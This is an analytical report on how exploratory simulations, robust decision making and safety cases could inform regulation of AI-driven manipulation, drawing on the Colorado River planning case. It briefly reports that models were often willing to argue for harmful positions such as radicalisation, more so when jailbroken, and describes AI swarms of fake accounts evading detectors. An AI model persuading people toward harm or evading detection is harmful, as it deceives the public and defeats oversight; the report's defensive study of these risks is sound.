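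A model that nobody can validate may still help people reason. Bankes's examples include a fortiori arguments, in which the analyst tests an option under the assumptions that favour it most. If a safeguard still lets Y exceed the limit, a regulator can reject it without knowing which assumptions are true. For Bankes, the result of such a study is the argument, which people should be able to inspect without trusting the program. Bankes (2002), in *Tools and techniques for developing policies for complex and uncertain systems*, adds that the usual approach of choosing the policy that does best in a best-estimate model does not suit agent-based models.

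### How robust decision making works

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND turned exploratory modelling into a procedure called robust decision making. A robust option performs well compared with the alternatives over a wide range of plausible futures, even if it is not the best in every one. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. The procedure has five steps:

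1. The people involved in the decision list their goals, their options, the uncertain factors and the models that connect them.
2. Analysts run each option through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of values for the uncertain factors.
3. They search the results for the conditions under which each option misses its goals. This step is called scenario discovery.
4. They set out the trade-offs between the options.
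5. They revise the options to deal with the failures, add new futures and repeat the process.

The parties start with a set of possible safeguards and ask which assumptions would make each one fail. They don't have to agree on assumptions first, as they would in a conventional analysis that calculates the best option, so people who disagree about the future can still work on the same analysis.

For scenario discovery, analysts often use an algorithm called the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM). Suppose a regulator takes no action, and analysts simulate 1,000 futures with m spread evenly between 2 and 10 and p × d spread evenly between 0.005 and 0.015. Y exceeds 50,000 in about 56 percent of them. PRIM starts with a box that contains all the futures. It tries cutting a thin slice off each side of the box, which removes the futures with the lowest or highest values of one input. It keeps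 the cut that leaves the highest share of failures among the remaining futures, then repeats the process on the smaller box. The method is "patient" because each slice is thin, so one poor cut does little damage.

The analysts decide when to stop shrinking the box. One possible box contains every future with m above 4 and p × d above 0.008. It captures 84 percent of the failures, and 90 percent of the futures inside it are failures. A smaller box, with m above 5 and p × d above 0.01, contains only failures but captures just 55 percent of them. The spread example doesn't need PRIM, because its formula already shows when Y exceeds 50,000, but an agent-based model with dozens of inputs usually has no such formula.

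In one early application, analysts did use an agent-based model, to study whether governments should combine a carbon tax with subsidies for cleaner energy technology. The simulated producers chose between technologies and learned about them from one another. By varying 30 inputs, the analysts generated 1,611 simulations that all reproduced the economic history of 1950 to 2000 but differed by up to a factor of ten in emissions by the middle of this century. The tax alone did best when new technologies could spread easily and climate damage was low, and the combination did best otherwise. The combination was only slightly worse than the tax alone where the tax alone did best, while the tax alone was much worse than the combination elsewhere. This is an encouraging precedent for social simulation, because the analysts reached a useful conclusion without claiming to predict emissions.

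### A choice without a probability for m

Suppose p × d is 0.01, as in the middle case, and the regulator knows only that m could be 2 or 10. The regulator can require either safeguard A, which cuts R by 20 percent, or safeguard B, which halves the first exposures. An option's regret in a given future is the difference between its result and the best result any option achieves in that future. If m is 10, for example, A gives the best result, 35,714, so the regret of taking no action is 100,000 − 35,714 = 64,286.

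| | Y if m = 2 | Y if m = 10 | Regret if m = 2 | Regret if m = 10 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 20,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 64,286 | 64,286 |
| Safeguard A | 16,667 | 35,714 | 6,667 | 0 | 6,667 |
| Safeguard B | 10,000 | 50,000 | 0 | 14,286 | 14,286 |

A regulator who wants to minimize the largest regret chooses A without needing a probability for m. B is better if m is 2, but wrongly choosing A does less than half as much harm as wrongly choosing B.

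The regulator can also calculate the probability at which its choice would change. A leads to fewer lasting changes on average if the chance that m is 10 exceeds about 32 percent. Experts who cannot agree on an exact probability may still agree on whether it is above or below that figure.

The table leaves out the burden each safeguard imposes, which could reverse the choice. If the regulator considers the extra burden of A over B as bad as about 3,800 lasting changes of belief, the two have the same largest regret. If the extra burden is any greater, B is the better choice. It could well be greater, because a limit on forwarding inconveniences every user of a platform.

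### The Colorado River

The US government recently used these methods for a much larger decision. The Colorado River supplies water to about 40 million people, and the main rules for its two biggest reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, expire in 2026. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) treats the river's future flow as deeply uncertain. Scientists expect less water but disagree about how likely any particular decline is.

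The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) explains how the agency, which manages the dams, compared the options in a draft published in January 2026. It combined 400 possible sequences of river flow with three starting levels for the reservoirs to create 1,200 futures, and ran every option through all of them, up to 2060. It then ranked the options by the share of futures in which each met a goal, such as keeping Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month. Below 3,490 feet, the dam cannot generate power. The agency and outside specialists set such goals for 17 resources, including fish, electricity and air quality.

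The agency also ran PRIM on one measure of river flow at a time to keep the results easy to interpret. It found that one option would probably let Lake Powell fall below 3,500 feet if the river averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year over ten years. The worst ten years on record, from 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million. The agency can therefore conclude, without forecasting river flow, that this option would probably fail if those conditions returned.

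The final version of the analysis, the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), added a new preferred option in July. The option sets broad limits for ten years and leaves the exact rules to guidelines that officials expect to rewrite every two years. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) announced the option's adoption on 21 August. In 2027 and 2028, Arizona, California and Nevada will together receive 6.25 million acre-feet a year instead of the normal 7.5 million. KUNC's *Colorado is spared from mandatory cuts as feds finalize Colorado River rules* (2026) quotes California's lead negotiator calling the plan "a bridge, not a permanent solution".

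It is hard to tell how much the simulations influenced this decision. According to the National Law Review's *Interior’s Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge* (2026), the government justified it by citing drought, low reservoirs, doubts about the infrastructure at one dam and the seven states' failure to agree. The analysis had a clearer effect on the options. By November 2025, 791 people had registered for a website where they could design rules and test them in thousands of futures. The Bureau of Reclamation says this tool played a major role in shaping one of the draft's options.

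The method also could not produce an option that works in every simulated future. The Bureau of Reclamation concedes that in critically dry futures, even unprecedented cuts may not stabilise the reservoirs.

### A threshold as a signpost

Robust plans usually include signposts, which are monitored conditions that trigger a prepared response. In simulations of the framework the government adopted, upstream reservoirs can release extra water when Lake Powell is likely to fall below 3,525 feet. Below 3,500 feet, officials have to consult on further action. Both levels are above 3,490 feet, where the dam stops generating power, so there should be time to act.

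An AI regulator could treat a threshold the same way. If p × d is 0.01, safeguard B keeps Y at or below 50,000 as long as R is no higher than 0.9. The regulator could require B now, prepare A, and add it if the measured R on a large platform reaches 0.85. If R later rose to 0.9, Y would be about 17,900 with both safeguards, compared with 50,000 with B alone. The regulator would also revise the signpost as monitoring data arrived. If p × d turned out to be 0.012, B alone would keep Y within the limit only up to R = 0.88, so the regulator would have to add A sooner.

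Capability thresholds already resemble signposts, because a test result triggers safeguards that the developer has already planned. But a developer tests p before release, while R and S become visible only when people use the model. A regulator could therefore set a provisional threshold for p and tighten or relax it after learning more about R and S. The first value would still be partly a guess, but everyone would know when and on what evidence it would change.

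This works only if the response comes in time. Engineers can watch a reservoir fall over months, but a message can spread across a platform in days, and investigators need months to find out how many changes of belief last. The regulator would need earlier signposts, such as how often people pass on messages from suspected campaigns. Some responses may also be impossible by then. For instance, a developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights.

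### Who picks the futures and the options

Critics can object that the result now depends on the list of futures, as it depended on probabilities before. Analysts often measure robustness by the share of futures in which an option does well, and this share depends on how they space the futures. If they space R evenly between 0.5 and 0.9, B beats A in 83 percent of futures. If they space m evenly between 2 and 10, which covers the same range, B beats A in only 50 percent. If they extend m to 20, the share falls to 22 percent.

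The largest regret depends on the most extreme futures, but not on the spacing. If the regulator's higher value of m were below 8 instead of 10, the choice would switch from A to B. So a developer who wanted to avoid limits on forwarding would only have to argue that an m of 8 or more is implausible.

*Validation of exploratory modeling* accepts much of this criticism. It says the method's central problem is choosing a finite sample from infinitely many possible models and cases. Since researchers cannot validate the models, they have to validate their strategy, including which models they consider, how they sample them and how they draw conclusions from the results. The Bureau of Reclamation, for example, designed its river-flow scenarios to go beyond the historical record and leave few gaps.

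It also helps to report the conditions under which a safeguard fails instead of the share of futures in which it fails. If B fails when R exceeds 0.9, that remains true however many futures the analysts put on either side of 0.9. The Bureau of Reclamation's drought figures seem to have this advantage only in part. The agency says they do not depend on any one set of futures being correct, but it chose each cutoff so that about 90 percent of the futures it classed as safe met the goal, and a different mix of futures could move that cutoff.

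A safeguard's regret also depends on the other options on the list. Suppose someone proposes a team of fact-checkers who can undo up to 18,000 changes of belief. This leaves 2,000 changes if m is 2 and 82,000 if m is 10, so its largest regret is 46,286, the highest of the three safeguards. But because it leaves so few changes when m is 2, it raises A's largest regret to 14,667, while B's stays at 14,286. Adding the fact-checkers would therefore make the regulator switch from A to B, even though it rejects the fact-checkers themselves.

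Analysts can avoid this by scoring each option against a fixed goal, as in the Colorado study. But a fixed goal requires an amount, such as the limit of 50,000, and the simulation does not show what that amount should be. A fixed goal also does not help if a good option is missing from the list. Nevada sued over the Colorado decision within days, and the National Law Review reports that Nevada claims, among other things, that the government failed to consider a reasonable range of alternatives.

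### The price of caution

Robust choices can increase average harm, because unlikely futures may determine them. If m were 10 in only one campaign in a hundred and 2 in the rest, A would lead to an average of about 16,900 lasting changes per campaign and B to 10,400. By choosing A, the regulator would accept about 60 percent more harm on average to protect against the rare large campaign. This may be worthwhile if large campaigns do disproportionate damage, for example by deciding an election, but the regret table cannot show whether they do.

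Signposts can let a regulator hold back a costly safeguard until it seems necessary. An earlier study of the Colorado River compared fixed plans with adaptive ones, which added new measures only when reservoir levels or recent river flow dropped below set values. Continuing as before led to high regret in dry futures, as did taking every measure in wet ones. The adaptive plans did reasonably well in both, although some still did too little in the driest futures and too much in the wettest.

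The Bureau of Reclamation points out that a conventional risk analysis can also err in the opposite direction, leading to needlessly expensive decisions if the future turns out better than the analysts assumed. Neither method can remove this risk, but an adaptive plan at least gives the regulator a chance to change course.

### When every future contains the same mistake

Futures simulated with the same model all share its mistakes, however many are run. Every future in the regret table assumes that a limit on forwarding reduces R, and trying more values of m would not test that assumption. Suppose the regulator adds one future in which m is 10 but people get around the limit by copying and pasting. A then has no effect, so Y is 100,000 with A and 50,000 with B. A's largest regret rises from 6,667 to 50,000, and B becomes the robust choice.

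Bankes argues that when nobody can validate any single model, it isn't safe to draw conclusions without examining alternative models. For an influence campaign, these should include models with different structures that fit past campaigns equally well, and models in which attackers switch tactics. An independent group could also try to construct a plausible future in which the preferred safeguard fails. In the carbon tax study, a computer search for such futures found none, but it varied only the inputs of one model.

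No list of structures will ever be complete, and the omissions matter more for societies than for rivers. Even in a surprising future, the level of a reservoir will depend on how much water flows in and out, but modellers of influence have no comparable law to rely on. A regulator can, however, compare each real campaign with the simulated ones. If a campaign spreads in a way that none of the simulated futures contains, the regulator should treat that as a signpost too, and repeat the analysis before relying on its choice of safeguard again.

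## Whether simulations belong in safety cases or only in horizon scanning

A regulator can learn from monitoring real campaigns only after the AI model is in use. Before release, the developer has to convince reviewers that the risk is acceptable, and Google requires a safety case for this once a model reaches the company's manipulation level. A developer could include a social simulation in the safety case, or use simulations only for horizon scanning, a systematic search for possible future risks that helps people decide what to watch or study.

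### How a safety case works

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and the offshore oil, rail and aircraft industries later adopted them. Regulators in these industries had traditionally told companies which design rules to follow. After a series of accidents, critics objected that a company could follow every rule without asking whether the whole system was safe.

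Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, gave an early account of how the method could work for the most capable AI systems. A safety case has a stated scope, such as release to certain users with certain safeguards. Within that scope, it consists of these parts:

- A claim is a statement that has to be true for the system to be safe enough. The developer usually divides the main claim into smaller ones.
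- An argument explains why the smaller claims, taken together, establish the main one.
- Evidence, such as test results, supports the smaller claims.
- A defeater is a reason for doubt. It may show that a claim is false, that the evidence is unreliable, or that the claim doesn't follow even from sound evidence.

In an example by Buhl and colleagues, a risk is unacceptable if the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is 1 in 10 million per year or more. The developer uses tests of dangerous capabilities to argue that its model is not capable enough to cause such an event. The developer also allows for a year of expected improvements in how people use the model, and has to write a new safety case once improvements exceed that allowance.

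Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. Buhl and colleagues add that the developer has to justify its capability threshold as well as show that the model is below it. For manipulation, justifying a threshold requires some model of how a measured p leads to lasting changes of belief.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare safety cases for AI with established practice and find that they fall short of it. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. The same omission would be worse in a safety case about manipulation, where the hardest step to justify is generalising from a persuasion trial to a whole society.

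Feakins and colleagues also object that AI developers concentrate on tests shortly before release. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not because they pass a final test. A safety case should therefore cover a system from design to retirement. Otherwise it can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company already wanted to do. Their worked example covers weapons capabilities and deceptive AI systems, so it offers little guidance on small harms to very many people.

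Safety cases may not deserve all the trust that other industries place in them. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that little empirical evidence shows that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

### A fragment of a manipulation case

Suppose a developer wants to offer a new model through its own online service for six months. The developer's main claim is that the release does not add unacceptable manipulation risk. It calls the added risk unacceptable if more than one campaign in a hundred would cause over 50,000 more lasting changes of belief than the same campaign would with existing tools. For existing tools, p is 0.02.

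| Smaller claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The new model raises p by at most 0.005 | Trials in which people see messages from the new model or from existing tools | Attackers may write better instructions for the model than the researchers did |
| 2. Total exposures per first exposure, m, are at most 10, and the new model does not raise m | Data on past campaigns, or a social simulation | People may share the new model's messages more |
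| 3. The share of changes that last, d, is at most 0.5 | Surveys some months after the trials | Repeated conversations may stop beliefs from fading |
| 4. A campaign gets at most a million first exposures, S | Usage limits, account checks and platform data | Attackers may open many accounts |

Multiplied together, the four limits mean that the new model adds at most 1,000,000 × 10 × 0.5 × 0.005 = 25,000 lasting changes, half of what the developer's definition allows. The argument works only if all four limits hold together in at least 99 campaigns out of 100.

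The definition is permissive. With m at 10 and d at 0.5, existing tools cause 100,000 lasting changes, and the new model raises this to 125,000. A regulator who thinks 100,000 is too many should reject the definition, however good the evidence is.

Claim 2 is the weakest. If people share the new model's messages slightly more, raising R from 0.90 to 0.92, then m rises from 10 to 12.5. The new model then adds 56,250 lasting changes instead of 25,000, and the main claim fails.

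The developer might also claim that the model refuses to help with manipulation. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and Godbout, 2025) gives reason to doubt that claim. The study measured whether models try to persuade, regardless of whether they succeed. Many models were often willing to argue for harmful positions, including radicalisation, and jailbreaking (wording a request to get around the safeguards) could make them more willing.

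A population simulation could enter this fragment in four ways:

- As main evidence, it would replace the separate claims. The developer would simulate whole campaigns and report how many lasting changes the new model adds.
- As support for a bound, it would help to show that m stays at or below 10.
- As a challenge, it would serve as a defeater. A reviewer would simulate a campaign that breaks the limit and ask the developer to respond.
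- As a guide to monitoring, it would suggest what to measure after release in order to notice a dangerous campaign early.

### Simulations that reassure

The argument against using a simulation as the main evidence in a safety case is that its result depends on unvalidated assumptions chosen by the developer, who profits from a release. Suppose reviewers think there is a 20 percent chance that a model is dangerous. A developer who can choose the assumptions might get a reassuring result for 90 percent of safe models and 80 percent of dangerous ones. A reassuring result should then lower the reviewers' estimate only to 18 percent. If independent assessors had validated the simulation, and only 20 percent of dangerous models but still 90 percent of safe ones got a reassuring result, the estimate would fall to 5 percent. These percentages are invented, but no one can supply real ones, because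 there is no collection of AI models with known effects on society to test a simulation on.

The argument for including simulations is Epstein's point that expert judgement is also a model. A developer who removes the simulation still has to defend claim 2, and may end up relying on an expert's opinion that m is unlikely to exceed 10. Buhl and colleagues list making implicit assumptions explicit as a benefit of safety cases, and a simulation can do this for assumptions about how people influence one another.

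But writing the assumptions down does not show that they are true. A simulation can show that the added harm in the fragment reaches 50,000 when R is 0.95, but the developer still needs data showing that R stays below 0.95 in nearly all campaigns. The safety case then uses the simulation as part of its argument and the measurements of R as evidence.

That seems to be the right limit on its use, but a developer could easily exceed it. Reviewers may remember a precise simulated number better than the caveats around it. They could check whether the limit has been exceeded by crossing out every simulated number and asking whether the remaining evidence still supports the claims. If it doesn't, the simulation was the main evidence, even if the developer described it differently.

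### Simulations that challenge

Another position is that simulations should count only as evidence against a safety case. The developer claims in effect that no likely campaign will break the limit, so one realistic counterexample exposes a gap. Failing to find one proves little, just as a simulated attacker's failure does not show that a safeguard has no weakness.

Critics can object that this rule is unfair because someone who can choose any assumptions can simulate almost any harm. If they set R to 0.99, for example, m is 100 and the new model adds 250,000 lasting changes. They could "refute" the safety case of any model even slightly more persuasive than existing tools in the same way, so the challenge provides no information about this model in particular.

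The same kind of calculation shows why the objection is correct. The reviewers again start with a 20 percent chance that the model is dangerous.

| What the challenger reports | Chance of this report if the model is dangerous | Chance of this report if it is safe | Chance that the model is dangerous, given the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful route, with free assumptions | 95% | 90% | 21% |
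| A harmful route, with plausible assumptions only | 30% | 5% | 60% |
| No harmful route, with plausible assumptions only | 70% | 95% | 16% |

When challengers can choose any assumptions they like, finding a harmful route barely changes the estimate. When their assumptions must meet a plausibility standard, finding one triples the estimate, while finding none lowers it only from 20 to 16 percent. This asymmetry holds only if false alarms are rare and the search misses most of the real dangers. Finding none would also be reassuring if the search reliably found dangerous routes, but nobody has shown that any search of simulated societies does.

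A workable plausibility standard might have four parts:

1. The challenger gives a source or a reason for every important input. A value of R that researchers have measured in some real community would qualify, but 0.99 with no explanation would not.
2. The result survives a change of prompt, random seed and language model, which is the lowest level of audit that Ye and colleagues recommend.
3. With the same settings, the simulation also reproduces campaigns that failed.
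4. The challenger names a measurement that would show whether the route exists.

The third part would probably eliminate the most challenges. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes the campaign that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran on Twitter in 2016. One percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, and researchers found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. A simulation in which this campaign swings the election exaggerates something.

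Uneven exposure could be part of the reason. Suppose a million exposures reach 100,000 people and p is 0.05. If everyone gets ten exposures, about 40,000 people change their belief at least once. If 1 percent of people get 70 percent of the exposures, only about 15,000 do. A challenger who assumes even exposure would overstate the number of people affected in the second case by a factor of more than 2.5.

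The standard should not be so strict that only proven harms meet it. Campaigns that use better AI systems may succeed where the 2016 campaign failed. Schroeder and colleagues think human labour, blunt messages and slow improvement limited that campaign. A challenger could accept that it failed and show which of these limits must be removed for the simulated campaign to succeed.

A plausible challenge should not automatically block a release, because competitors and critics could then stop any model with little effort. But the developer should have to answer it on the record, by measuring the doubtful quantity, adding a safeguard or narrowing the scope of the release. Engineers already have a suitable tool in the hazard log, where a company lists each hazard and tracks what it has done about it. Feakins and colleagues recommend such logs for AI.

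They are more sceptical of the related idea of having someone write a separate "risk case" alongside the safety case. They point out that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. Their criticism does not apply to defeaters, which challenge particular steps inside the safety case.

### What simulations add to horizon scanning

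Several governments routinely use horizon scanning. The UK's Government Office for Science publishes a toolkit of methods for officials, and Singapore has had a national programme since the 2000s. Analysts typically collect early signs of change from research, news and conversations with experts. They group these signs, discuss which could matter and how soon, and give a short list to the departments that would have to respond. The list can include unproven risks. A department may then fund research, prepare a plan or keep watching.

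A list of this kind usually treats each change separately, whereas a simulation can combine them. In the middle case of the spread example, doubling the first exposures raises Y from 50,000 to 100,000, and so does raising R from 0.8 to 0.9. Making both changes raises Y to 200,000, but an analyst who adds the two effects would expect 150,000. This may be a reason to study cheap AI-written messages and changes in sharing together.

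Schroeder and colleagues propose a more specific use. They want platforms to test their fake-account detectors against simulated AI swarms before every election. A swarm is a large group of AI-controlled accounts that coordinate while posing as separate people. Platforms usually detect fake accounts by looking for suspiciously similar behaviour, which a swarm can avoid by giving each account its own style and schedule. The simulation would copy the platform's user network, posting rhythms and recommendation algorithm. Engineers would use the resulting activity to adjust the detectors, then let the simulated swarm try to evade them again.

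They argue that defenders rarely have access to the code or decision-making logic of a hostile swarm, so simulation "may be the only reliable window" into how it might behave. Simulation may well be the only way to study that behavior, but that doesn't make it reliable. Engineers can fix the weaknesses they find when a detector misses a simulated swarm, but even if the detector catches 95 percent of simulated accounts, nobody knows what share of real ones it would catch.

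Engineers can, however, check false alarms on real users, and should do so before trusting an adjusted detector. Suppose a platform has 10 million accounts, 5,000 of which belong to a swarm. A detector that catches 95 percent of the swarm and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would flag 4,750 swarm accounts and 99,950 real people. Schroeder and colleagues warn that people will misidentify genuine users as bots, which could add to public distrust.

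They also hope to use simulations to map "persuasion ceilings", meaning the most influence a swarm could achieve. This is much more ambitious than finding a weakness in a detector because it requires estimating an amount, so it needs the same validation as a risk threshold.

In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues propose using simulations to test public institutions. They ask, for example, how many AI-written submissions a public consultation can receive before officials can no longer find the useful ones. This is probably easier to simulate than a change of belief, because an agency can measure how many submissions its staff read in a day. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want modellers to calibrate such simulations against real data, and agencies to monitor deployed systems and share reports of near misses.

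But they also propose using adversarial simulations to validate the thresholds at which public bodies must add safeguards. A simulation can show that a threshold fails under certain conditions, but it can't validate the threshold unless somebody has first validated the simulation.

Confining simulations to horizon scanning also has a drawback, because a developer could file every worrying result under "future risks" and release the model anyway. A rule would prevent this by requiring the developer to answer a simulated route in the safety case once the route meets the plausibility standard for challenges and applies to the model under review.

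### A test with emergency planners

There is little evidence on how officials use simulations with language-model agents. In one study, *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, Li, Das and Shirado (2025) worked with a university's emergency planners for 16 months.

Their first simulation addressed the problem closest to manipulation. In it, 100 simulated students received an official lockdown message and discussed it online, so that the planners could see how misunderstandings might spread. The planners agreed the problem was important but doubted the simulation was useful, because they could not check it. One pointed out that important conversations may happen in private channels or among people in other countries.

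The group turned to simulating an evacuation of the annual graduation ceremony, which the planners could observe. Li and colleagues attended the ceremony in May 2025 and found that more than half of the crowd were family and friends, and that the worst congestion arose where students went to meet them. Their simulation had no family members, so they added them and increased the number of agents to about 13,000, the size of the real crowd. The planners then judged that the simulated departure matched what they saw every year.

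This gave them enough confidence to simulate severe weather and a bomb threat. In the weather scenario, opening an unused exit cut the time needed to evacuate 80 percent of the crowd by 23 percent, while moving the volunteer coordinators made little difference. The university began a formal review of the exit. The planners also adopted two changes to procedures and training, including separate instructions for different kinds of emergency.

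The study is encouraging for modest uses of simulation. The planners understood the stadium, could correct the simulation when it looked wrong, and mostly used it to improve training. But after trusting it for an ordinary departure, they also trusted it for an emergency, although nobody had observed how this crowd behaves when afraid. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and did not test whether the changes make anyone safer.

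Li and colleagues' work also gives weak support for simulating manipulation. They think social simulations are most worthwhile when a familiar situation recurs and officials can observe it and control the possible responses. They say the governance of online misinformation often lacks these conditions. A platform could meet some of them because it can observe ordinary sharing and change its own rules, but an AI developer usually can't do either.

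### Preconditions for using a simulation in policy

Even a simulation first used for horizon scanning can gain unwarranted authority. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) warn in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that a provisional result can become an established baseline once it enters the official record, and that people may then calibrate later models against it.

Suppose an exploratory simulation suggests that m is 5. A regulator quotes the figure in a report, a developer cites the report in its safety case, and another developer adjusts its simulation until it also gives 5. Reviewers see three sources that agree, but all three derive from one guess. If m is really 10 and d is 0.2, the guess sets the threshold for p at 0.05 instead of 0.025. A regulator could reduce this danger by attaching an expiry date and a list of permitted uses to every simulated figure.

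Luo and colleagues propose three preconditions, of which accountability matters most for a safety case. Whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation, especially if they have an interest in the result. The official record should show who chose the scenarios, who validated the model and what it cannot capture. Affected people should also have a formal way to contest the simulation and how officials use it. In the fragment, the developer could pay for a simulation of m but could not choose who checks it, and the record would show who decided that m would not exceed 10.

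The other preconditions concern the people being simulated. Luo and colleagues say that modellers should not simulate a population without its participation, and should not present simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results. Members of a community may notice errors that outside experts miss. For example, they might know that political messages in their community travel mainly through family group chats, which would change R. Luo and colleagues want community members to help choose the scenarios and outcomes as well as comment on finished results. If modellers can't validate a simulation for some group, they should exclude that group from its scope and say so prominently.

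This would be hard to do for a campaign that could target anyone in a country. A developer could at least involve the communities that past campaigns have targeted most. Leaving those communities out of scope would be honest, but the safety case would then not cover some of the people at greatest risk.

Luo and colleagues also point out that an accurate simulation of people can help those who want to harm them. An attacker could use a good simulation of an influence campaign to rehearse one. Withholding the model could limit this risk, but it conflicts with the demand for openness because outsiders could not examine the model. One compromise would be to publish the assumptions and validation results but give the working program only to independent reviewers.

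The preconditions are proposals from a workshop paper, and no one has tested whether they lead to better decisions. Independent validation is also impossible without data to validate against, and in that case the simulation cannot support the claim under the rule.

### Other evidence for a manipulation case

Trials with human participants are the best evidence for claim 1, and they can be large enough to detect the small difference in the fragment. If p is 0.02 for both the new model and existing tools, about 6,000 people in each group would give a margin of error of 0.005 on the difference at 95 percent confidence. Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101 people, so a trial of 12,000 is feasible. The trial should use short messages in something like a real feed.

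Developers should keep tests on people separate from tests on other AI systems. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* includes tests in which one language model tries to change another's opinion through dialogue. Such tests are cheap and can help researchers choose which models or tactics to try on people, but they do not measure p for human readers.

Trials provide almost no evidence about claim 2. A staged release that starts with a limited group would provide data on sharing, and the limit would make the safety case easier to defend than a simulation could. If early users could create at most 100,000 first exposures per campaign instead of a million, the new model would add 50,000 lasting changes only if m reached 200, which requires an R of 0.995. The developer would no longer need to know whether m is 5, 10 or 20.

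Staged release also has weaknesses. A developer can more easily limit how many messages people generate than how many people see each one. Attackers may wait for the full release, so an absence of attacks in the first stage does not prove that they have no interest in the model. A developer who publishes the model's weights cannot release it in stages, because anyone can copy and run it from the first day.

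Monitoring after release can test the claims about m and d, but it can't quickly establish that fewer than one campaign in a hundred exceeds the limit. To be 95 percent confident of that, investigators would have to measure about 300 campaigns and find none above the limit. They are more likely to notice that one of the smaller claims is false. For example, if the measured R in some community reached 0.92, claim 2 would be false even if no campaign had yet done serious harm.

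A developer could therefore state in the safety case which measurements would lead it to reopen the case. A simulation can help choose these measurements without anyone having to trust its numbers. By simulating many campaigns, the developer might find that those that grow very large usually pass through several communities in their first days, while the others stay in one. Investigators could check whether this early sign predicts growth in real campaigns, and drop it from the monitoring plan if it doesn't.
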